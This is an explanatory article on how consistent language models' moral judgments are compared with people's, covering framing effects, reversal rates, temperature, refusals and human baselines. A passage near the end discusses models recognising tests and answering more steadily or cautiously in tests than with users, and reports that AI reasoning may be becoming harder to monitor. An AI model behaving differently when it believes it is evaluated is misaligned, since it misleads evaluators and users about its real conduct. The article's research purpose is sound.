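# How consistent language models' value judgments are, compared with people's

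## Value judgments, survey instruments and how a language model answers them

A value judgment is an answer that says what is right, wrong, better or worse, or which policy or act the respondent favours. People give value judgments in conversation, opinion polls and psychology experiments. Psychologists have known for decades that these judgments can change with the wording of a question, with the questions that came before it, or from one week to the next. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give value judgments when asked, and their answers change too. Some researchers conclude that the models have no stable values. Since people's answers also change, that conclusion depends on how the models' consistency compares with people's.

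In a well-known example, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would send it down a side track, where it would kill one. People agree more readily with pulling the lever when the question is worded in terms of saving the five than in terms of killing the one, although they know in both versions who will live and who will die. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, takes the example from an experiment that Petrinovich and O'Neill published in 1996. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, later gave the same people differently framed versions of moral questions, so that each person's answers could be compared. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the lever question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the prompt only named the trolley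 problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o seldom answered yes and often refused or hedged. It answered yes every time when the prompt described the scene in full before asking the same question.

Researchers use such answers to infer what values a model has picked up in training. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared two OpenAI models on two dilemmas and interpreted the difference as a shift in "moral stance". The inference works only if the answers depend on something lasting in the model. Likewise, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that a person's moral judgment is weak evidence of a character trait if they reverse it a week later for no reason.

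People also take moral advice from chatbots. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers were in favour and others against. They then showed each participant in an experiment one of these answers. Participants' judgments of a trolley case moved towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

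Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) note in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that some researchers have also proposed using language models as substitutes for human respondents in psychology experiments. A substitute must change its answer when, and only when, the people it replaces change theirs, so perfect consistency would be a defect if those people are inconsistent. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tests the proposal with pairs of sentences that look nearly identical but differ in meaning, such as cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" and "to shave him".

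### Attitude surveys and sacrificial dilemmas

An instrument is a fixed set of questions or dilemmas with a fixed way of answering. Unlike a mathematics test, an instrument for value judgments has no agreed answer key, which is why consistency matters. Demaree-Cotton observes that even without agreement on which moral claims are true, two contradictory answers to one question cannot both be correct, so an inconsistency reveals an error without showing which answer is wrong. People also ordinarily expect moral judgments to be consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong remark that nobody objects to a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but a person who condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday owes an explanation.

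Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of instrument. One is the attitude survey, in which respondents say how far they agree with general statements, or which policy they prefer. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, respondents rate short moral statements, and researchers turn the ratings into scores for concern with harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the theory behind that questionnaire to models and compares them with a national sample of US adults.

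In a sacrificial dilemma, an agent must give up something of value, usually one person's life, to prevent another loss, usually of several lives. The two standard cases are the switch and the footbridge. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used pictures to present both cases and asked, "What should the man in blue do?"

- Switch: A man in blue is standing by railway tracks when he sees an empty boxcar rolling out of control, fast enough to kill anyone it hits. Five people are on the main track ahead, and one person is on a side track that does not rejoin it. If the man does nothing, the boxcar will hit the five and not the one. If he flips a switch next to him, the boxcar will take the side track and hit the one and not the five.
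- Footbridge: The man in blue is standing on a footbridge over the tracks when he sees the same kind of runaway boxcar, with five people on the track ahead. Near him is a large person, heavy enough to slow the boxcar; the man himself is too light. If he does nothing, the boxcar will hit the five. If he pushes the large person, that person will fall onto the track, and the boxcar will hit that person, slow down and not hit the five.

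Other researchers replace "boxcar" with "trolley" or put the reader in the man's place, but keep the same structure. Flipping the switch kills one person as a foreseen side effect, whereas in the footbridge case the person's death is the means of saving the five, and the push requires personal force. Someone who would flip the switch but not push is therefore not necessarily inconsistent. Researchers usually call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the view that the best act is the one with the best overall outcome. They call the refusal "deontological", after the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about a better outcome. Himmelreich warns that the label "utilitarian" may be too strong, since people can endorse the sacrifice without any impartial concern for others.

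Response formats also vary. Some researchers ask for yes or no. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used everyday quarrels instead of the boxcar scenario. They took these from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had models choose among five verdicts, such as that the narrator is at fault or that nobody is.

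### From a question to an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Suppose a prompt limits the answer to yes or no, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". If the program picks at random in these proportions, which is called sampling, the same prompt will return "Yes" about seven times in ten.

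A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities in the example stay at 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.5, the chance of a yes rises to about 0.84. Near 0, the program almost always picks the more likely token, and *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, describes a temperature of 0 as approximately deterministic. But Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, saw verdicts occasionally differ between identical requests at that setting.

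Studies use different temperatures. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used 1 in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, and Madur used 0 for three models and the providers' defaults for two others. The choice affects the results because the same model, with the same training, will contradict itself more often at 1 than at 0.

Within a conversation, a model's input includes the earlier questions and its own replies. A new conversation normally starts empty, unless the product has a memory feature that carries notes over. People can remember an earlier answer and repeat it. To make this less likely, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names before putting their dilemmas to the same people a second time. Researchers testing a model without a memory feature can prevent such recall by starting a new conversation.

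The input can also contain a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. Himmelreich did not use one. A chatbot on a company's website typically has one, so it may give different answers from the same model accessed directly. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) uses data from the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, with whatever settings the companies had chosen.

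The probabilities come from training in two broad stages. In the first, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting raw text predictor will continue a moral argument on either side. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by making some kinds of reply more likely than others. Companies do this in different ways. Madur lists, among other methods, written principles and human preferences for Claude, feedback from AI systems for Gemini, and rewards for checkable answers for DeepSeek-V3.1. Both stages may influence a value judgment, and it is impossible to tell from an answer alone which of them did.

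Post-training also teaches models to decline some requests, so a model may not give a verdict on a moral question. Studies handle these refusals in incompatible ways. Himmelreich counts them separately from yes and no. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* followed a refusal with a standard message asking the model to choose one of the options. CORDA counts a refusal as doing nothing, on the grounds that inaction also has foreseeable consequences. If a model declined the footbridge question, CORDA would record it as letting the five die, while Himmelreich would record it as giving no answer.

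Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is sampled like any other text, and the answer depends on it, so two runs can reason differently and reach different verdicts. Providers let users turn reasoning on or off without changing the model, and Madur compared five models in both conditions. These conditions differ between models. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per reply and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. The lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash reduces reasoning but does not remove it.

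### One answer and many

A single reply is one draw from a distribution, which is the set of possible answers with the probability of each. Suppose one model answers yes with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.99. Asked once, both will most likely answer yes, so a single reply from each would not reveal the difference. Asked twice, the first will give opposite answers about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495) and the second about one time in fifty. Opposite replies to two wordings of a question may therefore result from the wording or from chance. Krügel and colleagues collected contradictory advice from ChatGPT, but either explanation is possible because each reply was a new draw as well as a response to different wording.

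Researchers ask a model the same question many times and compare how often it gives each answer. Himmelreich sent each version of a prompt 100 times. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 replies per scenario, using three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions. They treated the share of replies that chose to break a moral rule as the model's probability of doing so. Averaging gives a steadier number, but it can hide inconsistency. Across the two orders, a model that always picked the first option would score 0.5, the same as one that was evenly undecided.

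A poll of people also produces a distribution of answers. When 70% of people say yes, each person might still give the same answer every time, whereas a model that says yes in 70% of runs is giving both answers itself.

### The kinds of inconsistency

Researchers have looked for inconsistency by changing six things:

- Re-asking: they put exactly the same question again, to a person after some days or to a model in a new conversation.
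- Gain-or-loss wording: they describe one outcome as lives saved or as lives lost, which is the best-known source of framing effects, i.e. changes in judgment caused by describing the same situation in different words.
- Order: they change which question comes first, and any change that this causes in a later answer is an order effect.
- Yes-or-no wording: they turn the question round so that "yes" stands for the opposite choice, as in the example that opens 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, where a roommate needs help during an important call and the question is either whether to leave the call or whether to stay on it.
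- Answer format: they alter the labels, the order of the options or the scale, as when Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".
- Context: they change a fact about the situation, for instance, in an example from Sauter and Schirmer, whether a person would smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger or for their own child.

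A new context can justify a new judgment, but re-asking a question, relabelling its options or describing the same deaths in other words does not. Some changes are harder to classify. Himmelreich also replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", and a careful person could answer no to the first and yes to the second, since an act can be permitted without being what one ought to do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had first-person accounts of quarrels rewritten in a neutral third person. This kept the events but removed the narrator's tone, which a reader may reasonably have taken as a clue to how the narrator had behaved.

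## Measuring inconsistency in a person, a crowd and a model

Whichever of these changes researchers make to a question, they need a number for how far the answers moved. They use several such numbers, and a large value on one can go with a small value on another:

- Net shift: the difference between two versions in the share of answers favouring one option. If 60% approve of flipping the switch under one wording and 45% under another, the net shift is 15 percentage points.
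- Reversal rate: the share of respondents, or of a model's repeated answers, that land on opposite sides in the two versions.
- Retest reversal rate: the reversal rate when researchers ask exactly the same question again.
- Test-retest correlation: the correlation between the answers that the same respondents give on two occasions. It is 1 when the second set of answers follows the first along a rising straight line, and 0 when the first set gives no help in predicting the second in this way.
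- Cohen's d: the difference between two average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. If the average is 4.5 under one wording and 4.0 under the other, and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5.

These measures can give different results for the same answers. Suppose half of a group rates an act 7 out of 7 and the other half rates it 2, and that under a new wording the first half gives 6 and the second half gives 1. The average has fallen by a whole point and the correlation is perfect, but nobody has reversed, because everyone is still on the same side of the midpoint. The correlation can also be low when most people repeat their answers. If 95 out of 100 people say yes on each of two occasions, but none of the five who say no the first time say no the second time, then 90% of the group gives the same answer twice, yet the correlation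 is slightly below zero.

Two of these measures cause problems when the respondent is a single model. Cohen's d divides by the spread of the answers, so it can be very large or undefined for a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. A correlation across respondents needs more than one respondent, so with one model researchers have to correlate across questions. A model can then score close to 1 by rating theft low and charity high on both occasions, even if its answers to the hard questions are close to random.

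Experimental design also limits which measures researchers can compute. In a between-subjects design, different people see different versions, which is enough to calculate a net shift or Cohen's d. To count reversals, researchers need a within-subject design, where the same person or model answers both versions.

### What a net shift leaves open

Let p be the share of people who favour an option in the first version, q the share who favour it in the second, and x the share who favour it in both. Then p − x favour it only in the first version and q − x only in the second, so the reversal rate is p + q − 2x. A between-subjects experiment measures p and q, but this only sets limits on x. The largest possible x is the smaller of p and q, which gives a reversal rate of |p − q|, the size of the net shift. The smallest possible x is 0, or p + q − 1 if p and q add up to more than 1, which gives a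 reversal rate of p + q or 2 − p − q, whichever is smaller.

The best-known figures in this literature come from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which describes the same public-health programme in terms of either lives saved or deaths. In the lives-saved version 72% of people favour the programme, and in the deaths version 22% do, a net shift of 50 points. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example. If 100 people answered both versions with these results, between 50 and 94 of them would change their answer. At the low end, 22 favour the programme both times, 50 favour it only in the lives-saved version, and 28 never favour it. At the high end, nobody favours it both times, and 72 favour it only in the lives-saved version, 22 only in the deaths version, and 6 in neither. The group percentages alone are not enough to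 narrow that range.

A net shift of zero is even less informative. If half the respondents say yes to each version, the reversal rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, because switches from yes to no can cancel out switches from no to yes.

### Reversals that no framing caused

If a model answers yes to a question with probability 0.6, two replies to that question from separate conversations will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If a researcher instead worded the question in two ways, collected one reply to each version and saw opposite verdicts in 48% of pairs, they would have found no effect of wording. The baseline for judging reversals between versions is therefore the retest reversal rate, which is how often the verdict changes when the same wording is repeated.

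For people, the floor depends on how the crowd is made up. If a crowd splits 60/40 and its members never change their minds, the retest reversal rate is zero. If every member has a 60% chance of saying yes each time, the rate is 48%, the same as for the model. Researchers can tell the two crowds apart only by asking the same people again, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did in their 2022 study of moral judgments a week apart.

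A model with no memory between conversations is simpler than a crowd because its replies to the two versions are independent draws. The bounds on the reversal rate therefore become a single value, p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With shares of 72% and 22%, that is 62%. Re-asking each version would give reversal rates of 40% and 34%, an average of 37%. The gap of 25 points is the square of the net shift (0.5 × 0.5), and this relationship holds for any p and q. A moderate framing effect can therefore barely raise the reversal rate above the average from re-asking. If a model goes from 60% yes to 40% yes, the net shift is 20 points, but its replies to the two versions differ 52% of the time, only four points above that average.

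The temperature setting changes these figures even when the model stays the same. At a temperature close to 0, the program picks the likelier token. If the answer is a single token, the model that says yes 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other will then always say yes to the first and no to the second. Its net shift rises from 20 points to 100, and its retest reversal rate falls to zero. A model that says yes 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other has a larger net shift of 30 points, but at a temperature near 0 it says yes to both and the framing effect disappears. Results obtained at that setting therefore show only whether a change of wording moved the probability of yes across 50%, whereas a comparison with the percentages in a human experiment requires knowing how far it moved.

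### The dispute over the 80% estimate

Part of a dispute about human moral judgment depends on the difference between a net shift and a reversal rate. Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing makes moral intuitions too unreliable to accept without further support. Demaree-Cotton replied that he had never estimated how often framing changes a judgment, and she proposed a way to do it. By her definition, a frame determines a person's judgment if changing only the frame would have led the person to an inconsistent judgment. She illustrated the method with an invented experiment in which 90% of participants call an act right under one frame and 20% do under another. She inferred from the 70-point difference that there was a 70% chance that a randomly chosen participant would have answered differently under the other frame.

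She then applied this to published experiments. In one, by Haidt and Baron, a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a defect, and participants rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton concluded that 78% of the judgments would have been the same in either order. Across thirty statistically significant effects, the share left unchanged averaged 80%, which she thought was probably high enough for a judgment to count as initially justified.

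McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, reject the inference because a difference between two groups is not the probability that a randomly selected person's judgment depends on the frame. They add that the difference hides variation between people and between types of judgment. The bounds support their objection. Demaree-Cotton noted in passing that her method assigns zero probability of switching to people who gave the answer their frame discourages. This amounts to assuming that everyone whose judgment depends on the frame shifts in the same direction, which makes the reversal rate as low as the group figures permit. The table compares her figure for several judgments with the range the same data allow.

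| Judgment | Share agreeing in each version | Share determined by the frame, on her method | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act is right (invented example) | 90% / 20% | 70% | 70–90% |
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% / 66% | 22% | 22–46% |
| Karl should not turn the trolley (switch case) | 32% / 68% | 36% | 36–100% |
| Two acts that differ only in luck are equally good or bad | 62% / 66% | 4% | 4–72% |

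Demaree-Cotton called the case in the last row surely reliable enough, at 96%. Yet the percentages are consistent with almost three-quarters of the participants answering differently in the other order. Over her thirty effects, the upper bound on the share of judgments affected averages 69%, so the average share unaffected lies between 31% and 80%. Her estimate is the top of that range. It may still be near the truth, since a frame that pushes most people one way may push few people the other way, but that is a psychological assumption that cannot be tested with between-subjects data.

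The meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues does not supply the missing number either, because it converts results from 109 articles to Cohen's d, which, like the net shift, compares group averages. The experiments they analysed describe an outcome as a gain or as a loss, whereas most of the effects in Demaree-Cotton's table are order effects, and the remaining four come from replacing a named character with "you". She doubts that this replacement is morally irrelevant, because readers know much more about their own motives and abilities than about a stranger's. Since they studied different effects, McDonald and colleagues and Demaree-Cotton could both be right about the ones they studied.

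Within-subject experiments are a more direct test, but there are few of them. Of the articles that McDonald and colleagues collected, 86 used between-subjects designs and 19 used within-subject designs. They analysed the two groups separately because effect sizes from the two designs are not comparable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wrote in the same year that all earlier work on moral framing effects had been between-subjects, which seems to conflict with those 19 articles unless they defined moral framing effects more narrowly. They argued that between-subjects designs cannot, by themselves, give an accurate estimate of how much framing matters. Their own within-subject study covered four types of moral framing effect, and they concluded that it strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A result about these four types does not extend to moral judgment in general.

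Demaree-Cotton's definition concerns what the same person would have judged at the same moment under the other frame, but even a within-subject experiment has to ask for the second judgment later. By then, some people will have changed their answer for no reason, which inflates the reversal rate, and others will remember the first version and repeat their answer, which lowers it. A longer gap between the questions makes people less likely to remember the first version but more likely to change their answer for no reason. A third group that answers the same version twice, after the same interval, would directly measure how often people change their answer when the frame stays the same.

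Several irrelevant features may also influence one judgment at once. Demaree-Cotton raised this as an objection to her own argument and found no experiments that settled it. If three features each had an independent 20% chance of determining an answer, the chance that at least one did so would be 49%. This matters for tests of language models because each prompt has a particular wording, question order, set of option labels and answer format. A model whose answers rarely change when researchers vary one of these may change its answers much more often when they vary all four.

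The argument continued in commentaries on a book by the philosopher Joshua May, who held that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, disputed May's estimates and added that framing would be a problem even if they were correct. Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, dropped an assumption from her earlier paper that a belief must come from a defective process if it would have been different without some irrelevant factor. She imagines an experimenter who makes her angry before she reads a moral story. The anger makes her take the story seriously, and after weighing the victim's suffering she judges that the character acted wrongly. Had the experimenter cheered her up instead, she would have daydreamed and called the act permissible. Her judgment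 depends on an irrelevant mood, but she reached it by careful reasoning. On this view, a reversal rate measures how often answers change, but showing that people reasoned badly requires further evidence about how they reached those answers.

### One model against a person or a crowd

To compare a model with people, researchers have to decide whether a repeated reply corresponds to the same person answering again or to another member of a crowd. The choice can reverse the conclusion about which is more consistent.

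Suppose a survey question splits people 60/40, a tenth of them reverse their answers when asked again, and a model also says yes 60% of the time. Two of the model's replies will then differ 48% of the time. If its replies count as one person's retests, the model is far less consistent than people, who reverse 10% of the time. If they count as answers from different people, the model matches the crowd, because two people picked at random from it also disagree 48% of the time. A researcher may choose between these readings of the same data without noticing, since measuring net shifts compares the model with a crowd, while measuring reversal rates compares it with individuals.

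Whether to compare a model with one person or with a crowd depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model has a settled view, or who relies on it for advice, should compare it with one person. An adviser who, on the same facts, recommended the sacrifice to six clients in ten and opposed it to the other four would not be a better adviser because public opinion was split the same way. A researcher who wants a substitute for survey respondents should compare the model with a crowd.

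Treating different models as the members of a crowd avoids this ambiguity, but the models are not independent respondents. A handful of companies produce most of the widely used models and train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Agreement among twenty models from five companies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among twenty strangers.

Demaree-Cotton noticed a related ambiguity in the human data. If framing determines 20% of judgments, it may affect everyone a fifth of the time or a fifth of people all the time. She found the second possibility more worrying for the individual and suspected that the truth lies in between. A single model is only one respondent, but the same ambiguity arises across dilemmas. An average net shift of 20 points could come from a small shift on every dilemma, or from a complete switch on one in five and no change on the rest. In the second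 case, no dilemma shifts by the average amount, and anyone relying on the model would want to know which dilemmas to avoid.

### Averages, personas and refusals

Averaging a model's replies over several paraphrases, or taking a majority vote, removes the inconsistency that a comparison with people is supposed to measure. If 60% of a model's replies are yes, a majority vote over eleven replies comes out yes about 75% of the time, so two such votes disagree 37% of the time. With 101 replies per vote, disagreement falls to about 4%. But a user receives only one reply, and two single replies disagree 48% of the time. Human participants usually answer each version once, so their answers should be compared with single replies from the model.

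Some researchers instead give the model personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a retired nurse or a young conservative. Each persona stands for one respondent, so replies vary both between personas and when the same persona is asked again. Suppose that half of the personas say yes 90% of the time and half say yes 30% of the time. Overall, 60% of the replies are yes, and two replies picked at random disagree 48% of the time. Re-asking a single persona produces a reversal 18% of the time in the first half and 42% in the second, an average of 30%. The other 18 points come from differences between personas. The 48% figure is comparable to disagreement in a crowd, and the 30% figure to retests of individuals. Readers can't separate the two kinds of variation if a study reports only the pooled answers. Unlike differences between survey respondents, which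 exist before the survey, differences between personas also partly reflect the descriptions the researcher chose.

Researchers must also decide how to count refusals. Suppose that in 100 runs a model says yes 30 times, says no 20 times and declines to answer 50 times. If researchers drop the refusals, the model says yes 60% of the time and its retest reversal rate is 48%. If they count refusals as no (letting the five die), it says yes 30% of the time and the rate is 42%. If they treat refusal as a third kind of answer, two replies differ 62% of the time. Dropping refusals is most misleading when one wording produces more of them than the other. If a model declines mainly when the prompt contains the word "kill", the remaining replies to that wording are a selected sample, and the net shift between the two wordings combines a change of verdict with a change in willingness to give one. Researchers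 can avoid this problem by reporting the shares of yes, no and refusal for each wording.

### Equal conditions for people and models

A *human baseline* here is the measured inconsistency of a stated group of people on an instrument, against which a model's is compared. Recent guidance on such baselines comes mostly from tests of ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes ways to compare AI systems with people across cognitive tasks, recommends testing both under the same conditions, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. Research on moral judgment can easily fail to do this. A participant may read a page of introduction and then mark a seven-point scale, while the model gets only the dilemma and an instruction to reply with one letter. Any difference in consistency may then come from the format.

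The same paper proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because it is about abilities that people normally develop through education. That restriction suits value judgments less well, since people without that schooling also hold moral and political views, and leaving them out could change both how opinion is divided and how stable it is. For an attitude survey, a sample of the whole adult population is a better comparison, unless the model is meant to represent a narrower group.

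Attention is harder to equalise than instructions. Some participants in online studies click through without reading. If one in ten answers a yes-or-no question at random each time and the rest always give the same answer, 5% of the sample will reverse on a retest, although nobody who read the question changed their mind. Excluding inattentive participants therefore makes the human baseline more consistent. Both baselines are valid, but one describes people who are paying attention and the other describes survey participants as a whole. The attentive baseline is the more demanding test for a model, whose random variation can't be explained by bored skimming.

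*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, lists details that would settle many of these questions. Under this standard, developers who use a human baseline report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a baseline explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative. Nothing in this list is specific to weapons. For value judgments, the list should also include the country and year of the survey, since moral and political opinion varies with both.

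Even under equal conditions, a test may not measure the same thing in people and models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on a review of 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, cautions that constructs validated for humans may not apply to AI systems, and that those validated for one class of AI system may not apply to another. When a person gives similar ratings to several statements about loyalty, psychologists have evidence from many other people that the ratings reflect one underlying concern. A model could give similar ratings because it tends to choose the middle of any scale, in which case its ratings would be consistent but would not reflect a view about loyalty.

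### Famous dilemmas and recognised tests

Language models learn from textbooks, lecture notes and many web pages that describe the trolley cases and the disease problem, often with the published results and an explanation of the trick. Their answers to the famous versions may therefore reproduce what people have written about them, which can bias a comparison with people in either direction. A model that has learned the usual result may choose the safe programme when the prompt mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths, and so appear to respond as people do. A model that has learned the explanation may treat the two versions as equivalent and appear more rational than people, even if it would not do the same for an unfamiliar dilemma.

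Starting a new conversation does not remove memorised material, because it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. It may even make the model look more consistent, since the model will repeat a memorised verdict every time, which produces a low retest reversal rate. A better check is to write new dilemmas with the same structure but different people, places and numbers, and compare the model's net shift on these and on the originals. If the two are similar, memorisation probably matters little. Human participants need the same check, as many have also heard of the trolley problem.

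A model may also detect that it is being tested even when the material is new. A bare dilemma about a runaway trolley, with an instruction to answer yes or no, looks much more like a test than a normal user's question.

People in psychology experiments know that they are taking part in one, so a model's awareness of being tested does not by itself make the comparison unfair. It becomes a problem if it changes the answers to one version more than to the other, because the net shift is then partly an effect of recognising the test. It is also a problem if the model gives steadier and more cautious verdicts in tests than it gives to users, because the consistency measured is then accurate only for a situation that users are seldom in. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, although a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *How AI systems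 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AISI's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors of AI agents typically review written reasoning as well as actions, so reading a model's reasoning for signs of recognition may become less dependable too. Researchers can also place the same choice inside an ordinary request, such as a request for help with a letter to a hospital board that must decide which of two programmes to fund. The letter adds a reader and a purpose that the bare dilemma lacked, so both versions of the outcome should appear inside the letter, with everything else held fixed.

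## Asking the same question again

When someone reads the same dilemma twice and reverses their verdict, the wording cannot be the cause. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how often this happens in a 2022 study. Their 288 participants, nearly all from the UK, judged six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In every dilemma, an agent could cause one person's death so that five others would live. The dilemmas included the footbridge case and one in which the agent could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale, and a rating that crossed the midpoint counts as a reversal.

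| Dilemma | Test-retest correlation | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition (hostages) | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, by two points on average. Besides the 14% that crossed the midpoint, 5% moved onto it and 6% moved off it. Inattention explains little of this, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check in either session. The ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. The smallest possible crossing is two points, from 3 to 5.

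The transplant case had the fewest reversals but the second-lowest correlation, probably because its ratings bunched at one end of the scale. The gas case, which most closely resembles the switch case, had the most reversals, with one participant in five giving opposite verdicts a week apart.

### Whether people had changed their minds for a reason

Reversing a judgment isn't a fault if the person has thought of a better argument in the meantime. To test for this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session after another 6 to 8 days. Answers were slightly more consistent between the second and third sessions than between the first two, with a correlation of 0.74 and a reversal rate of 12%.

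The researchers reasoned that a change made for a reason should last. But participants who had reversed their answer to a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. The analysis accounted for some people changing their answers more than others, and some dilemmas producing more changes, so the result suggests that particular people were undecided about particular dilemmas.

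Two other checks also found little evidence that people reversed for good reasons. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who reversed. A questionnaire about enjoying difficult thinking and a set of trick arithmetic problems predicted it only weakly, and in opposite directions. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals. People often misreport why they changed their minds, so these results don't rule out good reasons, but they make them an unlikely explanation for most of the reversals.

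### Other moral questions

In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a thesis from the same project, Rehren (2020) found that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as judgments about items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and from a second questionnaire that treats morality as a set of rules for cooperation. Rehren had hypothesized that judgments about the dilemmas would be less stable because the dilemmas are hard by design.

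Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected retest correlations that other researchers had published for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Graham and colleagues found 0.71 for harm, 0.68 for fairness, 0.69 for loyalty, 0.71 for authority and 0.82 for purity. Curry and colleagues found lower correlations of 0.51, 0.46, 0.62, 0.59 and 0.75, in the same order. Purity was the most stable in both samples. The samples differ enough that any one figure may misrepresent how consistent people are in general.

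Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, asked people for yes-or-no judgments on five sacrificial dilemmas and asked again at least eight days later. They found a correlation of 0.66, the same figure as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), and concluded that people's judgments were highly consistent. However, Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each of six dilemmas and averaged the results. Random changes partly cancel out in a person's average, so it should be steadier than a single answer. A correlation of 0.66 between averages therefore suggests that the correlation between single answers was lower.

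These results nearly meet the conventional standard for tests, a retest correlation above 0.70. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that the acceptable error depends on the use, just as parts for a spaceship must be measured more precisely than timber for a garden shed. Some psychologists classify people as utilitarian or not from a single dilemma. At a reversal rate of 14%, about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

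### Four explanations of unstable answers

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse examined Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If opinions had drifted gradually, the same person's answers should have agreed less over four years than over two. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, they agreed about equally. Converse inferred that a small minority held a firm opinion on this question and that everyone else answered more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

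Achen reanalysed these data in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and argued that people have stable opinions, but that vague wording and coarse answer options add random error to their answers. Once he had estimated this measurement error and removed it statistically, the underlying opinions looked very stable. People with little interest in politics also had only slightly more error than people who followed it closely, which is hard to explain if the error comes from having no opinion.

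Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) argues that most people hold several conflicting considerations on an issue, rather than one opinion, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone who reads the footbridge case may one day think mainly of the five deaths and another day of shoving a stranger to his death, and give a different but sincere answer each time, with neither being a random error.

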